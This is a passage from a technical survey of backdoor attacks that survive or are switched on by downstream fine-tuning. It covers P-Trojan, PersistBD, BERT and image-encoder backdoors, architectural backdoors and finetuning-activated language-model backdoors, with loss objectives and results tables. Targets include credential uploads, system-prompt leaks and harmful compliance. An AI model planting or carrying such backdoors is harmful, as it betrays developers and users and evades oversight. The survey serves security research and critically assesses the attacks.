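| Llama 3.2 1B, rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, optimised for the refusal | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

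Both kinds of optimised trigger worked every time at release, so a high ASR then did not predict survival. Cui and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.20 for a rare-token trigger, whose ASR fell from 100% to 70% after training on clean reviews, and 0.60 for a P-Trojan trigger, whose ASR stayed at 100%. This agrees with the theory, but only two triggers were compared.

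Cui and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the backdoor loss after a total weight change δ no larger than Δ:

L_bd(θ + δ) ≤ L_bd(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos φ

Here cos φ is the cosine similarity, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, and β and υ are positive constants. They conclude that fine-tuning should not raise the backdoor loss when the gradients are perfectly aligned. Their formula guarantees this only if Δ is at most 2υG/β. For larger changes, the Δ² term outweighs the benefit of alignment, and the formula no longer rules out a rise. The complete survival in the table is therefore an experimental result that the theory does not guarantee.

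P-Trojan also made the model worse at mathematics. After all the training, the backdoored 1.5B model solved 41% of the problems, while a clean model with the same training solved 58.9%. Cui and colleagues do not report an FTR, but the model was 87.8% accurate on clean reviews, so it could have refused at most about 12% of them.

#### PersistBD

Zhan and colleagues kept the trigger fixed and changed the weights. Their method, PersistBD, trains an already backdoored model further before release to lower the backdoor loss, improve gradient compatibility and keep the model's behaviour normal on clean inputs.

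To improve compatibility, they use the fact that the inner product is the same in either order. If a clean step helps the backdoor, a step that strengthens the backdoor must also help the clean task. Let ĝ be the direction of G_bd and r the length of a small step against it. Then

L_cl(θ − rĝ) ≈ L_cl(θ) − rC

PersistBD trains the model to have a small clean loss after this imaginary step. This favours a high C and avoids the compute-intensive calculation of how the inner product depends on every weight. The attacker estimates the clean loss from 1,200 sessions on tasks that are not in the developer's data.

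| Model and release | S | C | ASR after SFT | ASR after RL | Benchmark tasks solved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary backdoor | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% | 6.7% |
| 3B, PersistBD | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% | 22% | 7.0% |
| 7B, ordinary backdoor | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% | 9.0% |
| 7B, PersistBD | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% | 76% | 9.0% |
| 30B, ordinary backdoor | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% | 4.7% |
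| 30B, PersistBD | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% | 36% | 5.3% |

PersistBD raised strength, compatibility and the final attack success rate (ASR) in every model. The 30B model had the highest strength and compatibility, but its ASR was only about half that of the 7B model. These two measures therefore seem more useful for comparing versions of one model than different models.

Zhan and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of strength and compatibility by making many versions of one backdoored model. Among versions with compatibility close to zero, the weakest had an ASR of 23% after SFT, and the strongest had an ASR of up to 95%. Among versions of similar strength, ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. The separation was only approximate, because the same weights determine both.

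On the 7B model, PersistBD without its aim of lowering the backdoor loss had an ASR of 5% after SFT. Without the compatibility aim, the released model had an FTR of 99%, and SFT brought the ASR to zero within one pass through the data. Removing the aim of normal behaviour on clean inputs had much the same effect, with an FTR of 87%. A likely reason for the rapid drop in ASR is that the developer's clean examples directly contradict a target behaviour that appears without the trigger. But the last two versions also had negative compatibility, so the experiment cannot show whether that or the high FTR mattered more.

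### How far the coding results apply

The results for the largest model raise the most doubt about whether the attack is practical. The clean 30B model solved 101 of the 300 benchmark tasks (33.7%). Planting the backdoor reduced this to 20 (6.7%), and the developer's training did not restore the lost ability. A developer who compared the released model with the clean original would probably reject it.

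Zhan and colleagues describe PersistBD's effect on normal performance as small, but their baseline is a model that the backdoor had already damaged. The experiment cannot show whether the smaller models suffered the same damage, because their clean versions solved none of the tasks. A competent attacker might plant a backdoor in a 30B model with less damage, but this experiment does not show that the backdoor would then survive fine-tuning equally well.

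Backdoors also seem to survive SFT better when the attacker's and developer's data can include sessions on the same tasks, as in the earlier experiment. There, the ordinary backdoor in the 3B model had an ASR of 49% after SFT, compared with 8% when no tasks overlapped. With PersistBD, the 3B model's ASR dropped from 74% to 21% when the overlap was removed, while the 7B model's dropped only from 80% to 74%.

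Shared data may explain part of this difference. PersistBD's clean data shared 470 complete sessions with the developer's, so the attacker could estimate the clean gradient more accurately. Shared data cannot explain the result for the ordinary backdoor, because the data used to plant it shared only two complete sessions with the developer's. Shared tasks or chance differences between training runs may have contributed.

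The only direct comparison of the methods also comes from the earlier data division. On the 7B coding agent, the ASR after SFT was 40% for the ordinary backdoor, 52% with a P-Trojan trigger, 80% with PersistBD and 100% with P-Trojan and PersistBD combined. P-Trojan's near-perfect results on film reviews evidently did not carry over to a harder task when it was used on its own.

These coding experiments used one target command and one scaffold, and the attacker knew the scaffold and the task domain. An attacker who didn't know them might instead tie the trigger to the model's internal representations, which many downstream tasks share.

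### Why other experiments found more or less survival

According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors persisted through SFT, RL from human feedback and training meant to remove them. One backdoor made models write code with security flaws when a trigger was present. Zhan and colleagues note that, in one configuration, models given the trigger inserted slightly more flaws after RL. Hubinger and colleagues discussed chance and better coding ability as possible explanations.

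Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied agents that used customer-service tools or browsed websites. In their inherited-backdoor experiments, the attacker released a model trained on heavily poisoned data, and the developer fine-tuned it on clean examples. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send a user's confidential information to the attacker. RL that rewarded successful tasks improved the agents' task performance but did not remove the backdoor, and Zhan and colleagues describe the attack success rate as essentially unchanged. The success rate of over 80% in Boisvert and colleagues' abstract is for a different attack, in which the developer's own fine-tuning data contain poisoned examples.

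Other studies suggest that fine-tuning weakens backdoors. Zhan and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (2025) as an earlier study in which clean training reduced the ASR. In Wen, Russinovich and colleagues' *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor made the model reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) when an input exceeded a certain length. The attacker planted the backdoor with programming data, and the developer then fine-tuned the model to classify news. The ASR fell to about 40%, while the model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% when starting from a clean base model.

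These results are compatible if survival depends on the amount of training, the data and the trigger. The amount of training includes how far the weights move as well as the number of steps. In Kurita and colleagues' experiment, a higher learning rate and smaller batches cut the ASR of their strongest attack from 100% to 63.1%, even though the attacker had the developer's data. So a claim that a backdoor survived RL means little without a measure of how much the RL changed the model.

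Fine-tuning on clean data similar to the backdoor's task can either remove the backdoor or preserve it. Clean film reviews almost completely removed Cui and colleagues' rare-token backdoors from the 1.5B and 1B models, but the P-Trojan backdoors kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Training the 1.5B model on programming and mathematics without film reviews lowered the P-Trojan ASR to 67% and accuracy on reviews to about 81%. With clean reviews mixed in, accuracy was 87.8% and the ASR stayed at 100%. Developers often mix in old data like this to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks. Doing so can also preserve a backdoor if its gradient aligns with that of one of those tasks.

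The target behaviour probably matters too. A classifier needs to produce only one wrong label, whereas Zhan and colleagues' coding agent had to issue a valid command with the right file and server address. Small changes to the weights can spoil a long command even if the model still reacts to the trigger. The ASR would then fall faster than the model's response.

Backdoor survival shows no clear pattern with model size. The ordinary coding backdoors survived best in the 7B model and about equally badly in the 3B and 30B models. In their own tests of attacks on fine-tuned models, Li and colleagues found that effectiveness depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Attacks that edit weights directly worked on older models but lost much of their effect on recent ones. Survival in BERT is therefore weak evidence of what will happen in a current model.

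Clean data can directly contradict a backdoor if it contains the trigger paired with normal answers. Kurita and colleagues chose rare words as triggers because a common word would appear many times in a developer's data with normal answers, and training would overwrite the backdoor. A trigger based on input length is also likely to occur by accident. Wen and colleagues tested this by adding 100 correctly answered examples of the triggering length to the data used to plant the backdoor. The attack success rate was 78.1% when the trigger was one exact length, but 94.9% when it was any length above a threshold. In their later test, some of the developer's news articles may have been long enough to contain the trigger with normal answers, which would have helped weaken the backdoor.

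## Backdoors that work whatever the downstream task

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker knew roughly what the developer would build. An attacker who uploads a general-purpose base model to a public site usually doesn't know what developers will build from it. One may turn it into a spam filter, and another may use it to sort news articles by topic.

The label that the attacker wants may not exist yet. A base model such as BERT converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. A developer who wants a spam classifier adds a new output layer, which turns the embedding into a score for each label. Until then the model has no "not spam" label, so the attacker cannot train it to give that label to messages containing the trigger.

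Researchers call a backdoor task-agnostic if the attacker plants it without knowing the downstream task. The attacker can still control the embedding. If every input with the trigger has the same embedding, whatever else it contains, then any output layer computes the same scores for all these inputs and gives them the same label.

### A two-dimensional example

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the argument. Let the embedding be h = (h₁, h₂). A developer building a spam filter trains two weights, w, and a constant, b. The filter labels a message as spam if the score

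z = w · h + b

is positive. The line where z = 0 divides the plane into a spam side and a non-spam side.

The attacker has trained the base model to map every message containing the trigger to the embedding V = (1, 1). If the developer's training produces w = (2, −1) and b = 0.3, all these messages score 1.3, and the filter labels them as spam. A spammer wants the opposite label, so the attacker also plants a second trigger with the embedding −V = (−1, −1). Messages with the second trigger score −0.7 and pass the filter.

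Another developer might use the same base model to classify film reviews and end up with w = (−1.5, 0.5) and b = 0.2. V then scores −0.8 and −V scores 1.2. The two triggers again lead to different labels, but the attacker could not have known in advance which label each would produce.

In general, the two scores are b + w·V and b − w·V. They have opposite signs whenever w·V is larger in magnitude than b. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) chose opposite vectors for this reason in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*.

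The argument is exact only if the developer leaves the base model's weights unchanged. Otherwise, training can move the triggered embeddings away from V and from each other. In the spam filter, V is 1.3/√5, or about 0.58, from the dividing line. If the line stays where it is, triggered inputs keep the same label as long as none of their embeddings moves further than that from V.

### Latent backdoors

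Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, planted backdoors for classes that the base model did not have. Suppose an attacker expects developers to build classifiers that recognise stop signs. The attacker collects pictures of stop signs and retrains the base model with "stop sign" as an extra class. The attacker also trains the model to give images with the trigger the same internal representation as real stop signs, then alters the output layer to remove all trace of the extra class.

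The released model cannot output "stop sign", but it already represents images containing the trigger much as it represents stop signs. When a developer trains a classifier that includes stop signs, the new output layer learns to label that representation "stop sign", so it gives triggered images the same label. Yao and colleagues call the original model the Teacher and the fine-tuned model the Student, although no distillation is involved.

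The attack works only if the downstream task includes the chosen class. Shen and colleagues also point out that the developer in these experiments retrained only the last few layers, which left the rest of the attacker's base model unchanged.

### BadPre, NeuBA and fixed representations

In 2021, several groups attacked BERT without choosing a class. During pretraining, BERT learns to predict missing words in a sentence. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) inserted a rare string into some training sentences and replaced the correct missing word with a random one. They continued BERT's pretraining on a mix of these and clean sentences, then fine-tuned the resulting model for ten tasks.

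The attack aimed only to cause wrong answers, so its measure of success was lost performance rather than attack success rate (ASR). With the trigger present, accuracy on film reviews was 51.3%, compared with 92.2% for a model built from a clean BERT. On a task with three labels, it was 33.0%, compared with 83.9%. Without the trigger, most scores were within about 1% of the clean model's.

Both triggered accuracies are close to chance, so the classifiers were either guessing or giving every triggered input the same label. The second explanation seems more likely, because in a test of whether two sentences were paraphrases, the classifier identified none of the paraphrases when the trigger was present. Random training answers could have this effect because a model cannot predict them from the sentence. Its best option is to predict the same general word frequencies each time, so its representation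 no longer needs to contain anything about the sentence.

The attack failed when Chen and colleagues used antonyms instead of random words, with accuracy on triggered film reviews at 92.3%. They suggest that a word and its antonym fit the same contexts. If so, the model would hardly have had to change its representation.

NeuBA, an attack that Zhengyan Zhang and others published in 2021, uses representations that the attacker fixes in advance. Shen and colleagues developed a similar method. They made two copies of BERT, froze one as a reference and trained the other. Let Tᵢ be the trained copy's representation of token i, and Tᵢ′ the reference copy's. On clean text, training minimises

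L = Σᵢ MSE(Tᵢ, Tᵢ′)

where MSE is the mean squared difference. On text with the trigger, it minimises

L = Σᵢ≠c MSE(Tᵢ, Tᵢ′) + MSE(T_c, V)

Here c is a special token that BERT adds to the start of every input, and most classifiers use its representation. The trigger changes this representation to V, while everything else stays close to the clean model.

To reach as many labels as possible, Shen and colleagues divided the 768 numbers of V into three blocks and filled each block with all 1s or all −1s. This gives eight vectors, each with its own trigger. After fine-tuning, the eight triggers reached 95% of the labels on average in a news dataset with four topics, but only 67.8% in a dataset with nine categories. With 16 triggers, the figure for the nine-category dataset rose to 82%.

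They also compared their method with NeuBA, using six triggers and inserting each one once. Their own triggers averaged an ASR of 78.3%. Three versions of NeuBA averaged between 31% and 36%, though some individual triggers did much better. In the model that NeuBA's developers released, one trigger had an ASR of 98.7% and the other five were at or below 30%.

Shen and colleagues' backdoor was in the layers that process the text, whereas Kurita and colleagues had relied partly on altered word vectors. When Shen and colleagues gave the backdoored model a clean model's word vectors, triggered text still produced the same representation, but when they gave the clean model the backdoored word vectors, the trigger had no such effect.

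### BadEncoder

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, returned to attacks on a chosen class. They used image encoders, which are models that output only an embedding. The attacker needs some unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class, called the reference image. Starting from a clean encoder f, the attacker trains a backdoored encoder f′ to minimise L₀ + L₁ + L₂, where

L₀ = −mean s( f′(x_δ), f′(r) )

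L₁ = −s( f′(r), f(r) )

L₂ = −mean s( f′(x), f(x) )

The function s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, r is the reference image, x is an ordinary image, and x_δ is the same image with the trigger. L₀ pulls triggered images towards the reference image. L₁ keeps the reference image close to its original embedding, so a downstream classifier should still recognise it. L₂ does the same for ordinary images, which preserves accuracy.

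The trigger was a white square in the corner. In most experiments, the developer trained a small new classifier on the encoder's embeddings without changing the encoder. The table compares the ASR with the share of triggered images that received the target label when the encoder was clean.

| Encoder | Downstream task and target | ASR | With a clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ten kinds of object, "truck" | 99.7% | 10.4% |
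| ResNet-18 | German road signs, "priority sign" | 98.6% | 2.8% |
| ResNet-18 | House numbers, "one" | 99.1% | 37.5% |
| CLIP, new classifier | German road signs, "priority sign" | 99.3% | 5.4% |
| CLIP, no new classifier | German road signs, "stop sign" | 99.8% | 2.0% |

The clean rate for house numbers is high because "one" is the most common digit in that dataset. Under the earlier definition of inheritance, the backdoor accounts for only about 62 percentage points of that ASR.

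OpenAI's CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, so it can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a traffic sign photo of a stop sign". The attack also works on this kind of classification (last row), although CLIP identified only about 30% of the ordinary road signs correctly.

The attack's success depends heavily on the reference image. With three different pictures of trucks, the ASR was 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The downstream classifier did not recognise the second and third pictures as trucks, so it rarely labelled triggered images as trucks either. Using all three pictures together gave an ASR of 99.2%, so an attacker can easily guard against this failure.

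### TransTroj and full fine-tuning

A backdoor is harder to preserve when the developer updates the whole encoder. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* that a white-square trigger has nothing in common with the target class, so nothing in the developer's data maintains the connection between them. Their attack, TransTroj, aims for embedding indistinguishability, meaning that triggered images and real images of the target class have embeddings too similar for a downstream model to separate.

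TransTroj first optimises the trigger on the clean encoder F. The trigger t is a slight change to every pixel, by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker chooses it to maximise

mean s( F(x + t), R )

where R is the average embedding of ten reference images. Only then does the attacker train the backdoored encoder F̃, to maximise

mean s( F̃(x + t), R ) + λ · mean s( F̃(x), F(x) )

The second stage resembles BadEncoder, with λ setting the weight given to normal behaviour. TransTroj adds the first stage. If the target is a dog, the optimised trigger contains features that the clean encoder already associates with dogs. A developer whose data include dogs trains the model to keep recognising those features, which should also help to keep the backdoor. P-Trojan searches for a trigger with high gradient compatibility for a similar purpose, but Wang and colleagues did not measure gradients.

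They fine-tuned every weight of three kinds of image model on six tasks, with 20 passes through each task's data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for four of the tasks.

| Base model and attack | Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | German road signs | 256 kinds of object | Breeds of cat and dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadEncoder | 9.8% | 5.8% | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-18, NeuBA | 13.7% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
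| ResNet-18, TransTroj | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| VGG-11, BadEncoder | 9.6% | 5.7% | 33.6% | 75.1% |
| VGG-11, NeuBA | 57.2% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 60.5% |
| VGG-11, TransTroj | 99.5% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| ViT-B/16, BadEncoder | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16, NeuBA | 82.0% | 67.9% | 56.3% | 65.0% |
| ViT-B/16, TransTroj | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |

TransTroj scores far higher than the other attacks in every column. Accuracy on clean images was usually within one percentage point of the clean model's, and the largest loss was 3.6 points. The optimised trigger seems essential. When an ordinary patch replaced it, with a sunflower as the target, the ASR on the 256-class task fell from 98.8% to 6.3%.

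On CIFAR-10, a classifier that ignores the trigger still gives the target label to about 10% of triggered images, because a tenth of them belong to that class. BadEncoder's results for ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are close to 10%, which is consistent with a backdoor that faded. The ViT result, 0.1%, is far lower, which suggests that the trigger still worked but led to a class other than the target, as it did with the unrecognised trucks.

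TransTroj's trigger already moves images towards the target class in the clean encoder, so a classifier built from a clean base model might misclassify some of these images too. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happens, so it is unclear how much of the near-perfect attack success rate depends on the altered weights.

### Conditions for survival

The evidence for these backdoors is strongest when the developer freezes the base model. BadEncoder's attack success rate on German road signs was 98.6% with a frozen ResNet-18, but 5.8% when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the full model. Different groups ran these experiments on encoders with different pretraining, so freezing may not explain the whole gap.

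A small learning rate also protects the backdoor, since it limits how far the embeddings drift. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the other models, which may be one reason NeuBA did best on it. It can't be the only reason, because NeuBA also did much better on VGG-11 than on ResNet-18, even though they used the same learning rate for both.

The amount of new data also affects whether a backdoor survives. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored BERT on between 1,000 and 512,000 product reviews. Most triggers began to weaken after 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Most of the classification datasets that Shen and colleagues found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples. Training on the same reviews up to 25 times weakened the triggers at first, but the effect soon levelled off. Zhan and colleagues later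 saw a similar difference between new and repeated data in their coding agents.

Their results also qualify the advice to use rare words as triggers. A word that appeared about 40,000 times in the developer's 8,000 reviews still worked as a trigger, with an average of 1.7 extra copies needed to change the label. Words that expressed an opinion worked less well. The attacker needed 8.4 copies of "great" and 14.8 of "bad", presumably because learning to judge reviews changes how the model treats these words.

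Finally, the attacker has limited control over the label. With a fixed vector, the attacker must test the finished classifier to learn which label a trigger produces. A reference image lets the attacker choose the class, but only from those in the downstream task. Wang and colleagues describe TransTroj as truly task-agnostic, but this restriction still applies. An attacker can improve the odds by planting several triggers. One ResNet-18 with triggers for five classes had an ASR of at least 98% on each of five downstream tasks.

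### Generative models

Most of these experiments predate 2025 and used models that are small by current standards (BERT has 110 million parameters). They also concern classifiers. A developer who fine-tunes a generative language model, by contrast, usually keeps its output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary.

Because the possible outputs already exist, the attacker can train the base model directly on the target behaviour, as Zhan and colleagues did with the command that uploads credentials. Some behaviours, such as the refusals that Cui and colleagues planted, also make sense in almost any task.

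The fixed representation is less useful to an attacker in a generative model. A classifier reads one embedding and gives one label, whereas a language model computes a new representation for each token it writes. If the trigger produced the same vector V at every step, the output layer would compute the same scores each time, and the most likely token would repeat. That could disrupt an application but could not produce a working command. To produce one, the attacker needs a suitable representation at each step, which in practice means training the model on the command.

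There is little direct evidence on whether task-agnostic backdoors work in models that generate text. Shen and colleagues tested classification and the recognition of names in text, and left text generation for later work. Chen and colleagues included question answering, but the model only had to select its answer from a given passage. The trigger reduced the model's score from 75 to 61, a much smaller loss than on film reviews. The CLIP experiments show that an attack can succeed without a new output layer, although CLIP was still choosing from a list of labels. The high attack success rates of task-agnostic backdoors are therefore poor predictors of how well they would work in chatbots and coding agents. Experiments that plant a complete behaviour in a generative model are better evidence.

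### Backdoors in the network's structure

All the attacks above store the backdoor in the weights, which further training can change. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put it in the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the model's code defines. They added a path that leads from the input image directly to a late layer and contains no trainable weights. Fixed operations on this path look for a small checkerboard of black and white pixels. If h is the late layer's normal input, the altered network uses

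h′ = h + A(x)

where A(x) is close to zero for ordinary images and very large when the checkerboard is present. The large values drown out everything else the network has computed, so the layers that follow receive nearly the same input for every triggered image. The effect resembles that of a fixed representation, and the classifier again gives all these images one label.

To test fine-tuning, the researchers took the role of an attacker who releases a classifier for ten types of German road sign. A user then fine-tunes it on the ten corresponding types of Belgian sign. The German set has 19,829 images and the Belgian set has 3,158. The researchers compared the structural backdoor with two kinds of backdoor in the weights, one made by poisoning the training data, as in *BadNets*, and the other by editing the weights by hand.

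The BadNets backdoor faded slowly as fine-tuning continued, and the handcrafted one vanished after a single pass through the Belgian images. The structural backdoor remained throughout, although the label it produced sometimes changed. The attacker could not choose the label, because the fixed path affects all the output classes in the same way, so the measure was accuracy on triggered images. A targeted version would need connections that treat the classes differently.

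The structural backdoor survived even when the user discarded all the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues reset the network to random values and trained it to recognise 12 celebrities, repeating this 50 times for each attack. The checkerboard reduced accuracy to chance, and in one example the network identified every face as Will Smith. The other two backdoors had no effect because they had been stored in the discarded weights.

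The backdoor survives only if the path has no trainable weights. If the detector also fires on ordinary images, training can adjust the rest of the network to cancel its effect. When the researchers used an automatic search to find backdoored architectures, fine-tuning removed nearly all the backdoors within a few passes through the data. Needing such a path also makes the attack easier to notice, because a developer who reads the code can reject any model with an unexplained connection from the input to a late layer.

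Distillation should not copy a structural backdoor into a student with a clean architecture, because the student never receives the teacher's connections. On clean images A(x) is close to zero, so the teacher's outputs contain almost no trace of the detector. Bober-Irizar and colleagues did not test distillation, but this prediction follows from their design. But if the distillation data include the checkerboard, the student can learn the teacher's wrong answers and store an ordinary backdoor in its own weights. And if the developer builds the student from the attacker's model code, the student has the structural backdoor before training begins.

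## Backdoors that downstream training switches on

The backdoors described so far are largely in place when the attacker releases the model. Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, for example, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% at release, and the attacker had to stop the developer's training from reducing it. Anyone who tried the trigger on the released model would have found the backdoor.

A model with a training-activated backdoor behaves normally at release, even when the input contains the trigger. The target behaviour appears only after the developer trains the model on clean data. Researchers therefore measure the attack success rate (ASR) before and after this training, and in a successful attack it rises from low to high.

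Yao and colleagues' latent backdoors come close to this, since their released model has no output for the target class until the developer adds one. The attack depends on the developer leaving most of the model unchanged. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) notes that the attack success rate drops from 99% to 0% when the developer trains every layer.

### The two-level objective

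Let θ be the weights that the attacker releases. The attacker simulates a developer by fine-tuning the model for k steps on some other dataset, which produces the weights F(θ). The aim is to find a θ that minimises

L_rel(θ) + λ L_bd( F(θ) )

L_rel measures how much the released model's answers differ from a clean model's. L_bd is the backdoor loss from the earlier analysis of fine-tuning, calculated for the weights after the simulated run. λ sets the balance between the two losses. The problem has two levels because the attacker must repeat the simulated run each time θ changes.

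By the first-order formula for a training step, switching on a backdoor is much harder than making one survive. Suppose the target behaviour has a probability of 0.1% at release, which is a backdoor loss of about 6.9. To raise the probability to 90%, the developer's training must cut the loss to about 0.1. Over 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, the inner product of the clean and backdoor gradients would have to average +6.8. A backdoor that is already active survives if the inner product stays close to zero.

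The attacker doesn't know the developer's data, so the simulated run can only approximate the real one. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is enough because most developers use similar gradient-based methods, which change the weights in ways that depend little on the data. The direction of the change may also hardly matter. If the model behaves cleanly only in a small region around the released weights and shows the target behaviour in most of the surrounding area, almost any large enough change will activate the backdoor.

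Both explanations imply that the attack should sometimes fail. Training that barely changes the weights might not move them out of the clean region, while long or aggressive training could erase the target behaviour as it erases other backdoors. Data that teach the model to respond normally to the kind of input the attacker targets should also weaken the attack.

### Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in language models

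*Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen, Vero et al., 2025) applied the two-level objective to language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Its method, FAB, assumes that changing a released weight changes the corresponding fine-tuned weight by the same amount. This avoids the most computationally demanding step, calculating how each released weight actually affects the fine-tuned weights. The attacker can then compute the gradient of the backdoor loss at F(θ) and apply it directly to θ. FAB also adds random noise to the released weights during the attacker's training and rewards the target behaviour in the noisy model.

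In the main experiments, fine-tuning alone activates the behaviour, which then appears on ordinary questions with no trigger in the input. It is therefore not a backdoor in the sense used so far, and the final version of the paper, *Watch Your Steps* (2026), calls it a dormant adversarial behaviour instead. The paper also describes a true training-activated backdoor, a variant in which the behaviour depends on a keyword in the prompt.

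The researchers tested three target behaviours: mentioning a fast-food chain in answers, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. The attacker simulated 50 training steps, each with one example from a general instruction dataset. The developer then trained the model for 2,000 steps, each with 32 examples, on one of four datasets. The table gives the share of answers that showed the target behaviour and, in brackets, the share for a clean model after the same training.

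| Target behaviour and model | At release | After general instructions | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3% (0%) | 0.1% (0.1%) | 11.3% (0%) | 27.5% (0%) | 48.3% (0%) |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% (0%) | 0.6% (0%) | 47.2% (0%) | 65.3% (0%) | 43.8% (0%) |
| Harmful compliance, Llama 3.2 1B | 14.2% (13.9%) | 51.5% (10.6%) | 82.8% (32.6%) | 93.0% (19.8%) | 73.6% (8.8%) |
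| Harmful compliance, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% (4.4%) | 55.5% (11.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) | 94.7% (24.2%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |
| Refusal, Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8% (2.8%) | 2.0% (4.0%) | 0.7% (0.4%) | 25.2% (3.1%) | not tested |
| Refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6% (2.6%) | 6.0% (5.6%) | 8.7% (0.5%) | 21.7% (6.3%) | not tested |

The comparison with a clean model matters most for harmful requests, because fine-tuning weakens refusals even without an attack. After training on programming data, the attacked 3B model complied with 89.9% of harmful requests. A clean model would have complied with 42.7%, so the attack accounts for about 47 percentage points of the attacked model's rate.

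Training on general instructions never activated the advertising or the refusals. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that training on such data teaches the model to give ordinary answers to ordinary questions, which directly conflicts with both behaviours. Training on mathematics problems conflicts with them much less, so the model can learn to solve equations and still advertise hamburgers when asked about something else.

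Knowing the developer's data did not help the attacker. When the attacker simulated training on medical questions, the advertising rate was 2.1% if the developer also used medical questions and 7.1% if the developer used mathematics. Attacks that simulated training on programming or mathematics were also weakest when the developer used the same dataset. This is odd, since a more accurate simulation should make the attack stronger, and the cause is unclear. Simulating training on general instructions worked best against all three specialised datasets.

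#### Evidence for a small clean region

Gloaguen and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of the released 1B model, without training it. This raised the advertising rate from 0.3% to 99.1%. With half as much noise the rate was 11.6%, and with a quarter as much it was 0.6%. This fits the idea that the model is clean only near its released weights.

Simulated training, rather than the attacker's own use of noise, evidently creates most of the dormant behaviour. A version made with simulated training but no noise still reached 94.5% at the highest of these noise levels, whereas a version made with noise but no simulated training reached only 2.5%. Adding noise does make the behaviour easier for a developer's training to activate. After training on medical questions, the advertising rate was 11.9% for the version made without noise and 40.1% for the version made with it.

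Keeping the behaviour dormant requires careful tuning. In the refusal experiment with Phi-2, a model trained with a low weight on clean behaviour already refused 95.8% of harmless questions at release. With a very high weight, the model still refused 10% at release, and only 22.5% after mathematics training.

The attack also makes the model less capable. At release, the 3B model with the harmful target solved 42.7% of the problems in a programming benchmark and scored 56.4% in mathematics, compared with 56.7% and 68.5% for the clean original. A developer who compared the two would notice, but an attacker can make the model better than the original at something else. Gloaguen and colleagues made a 3B model that was 6% more accurate than the original on a benchmark in Galician, a language that most models handle poorly. After fine-tuning, up to 92.3% of its answers contained advertising.

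### Changing the developer's settings

The results above come from one set of training choices. Gloaguen and colleagues varied those choices in the advertising experiment with the 1B model and repeated each run five times. The table gives the average advertising rates.

| Developer's training | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
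| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Adafactor as the optimiser | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Stochastic gradient descent as the optimiser | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The standard run used AdamW as its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, as did the attacker's simulation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while AdamW rescales the gradient for each weight separately. At the same learning rate, SGD may have changed this model too little to activate the backdoor. If so, the developer would also have gained little from the training.

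Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as strongly robust to these choices, including LoRA and the learning rate. Their results support this for the length of training, but hardly for the other choices. Doubling the learning rate or switching to LoRA removed most of the effect, and gradually raising the learning rate at the start, which is common practice, nearly removed it on programming data. The failures at both lower and higher learning rates fit the prediction that training can be too gentle or too forceful.

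An attacker may still accept these odds, because thousands of people can download a public model and the attack needs to succeed for only some of them. The advertising attack on the 1B model was also one of the weaker ones under standard conditions. The harmful-compliance attack might hold up better under other settings, but the researchers did not run the same tests on it.

### Dormant Backdoor

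Li, Wang and colleagues backdoored image classifiers using an actual trigger, a slight change to every pixel, which they optimised together with the weights. Their objective has the two parts given above, plus a term that keeps the model accurate on ordinary images after the simulated training. They simulated that training with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

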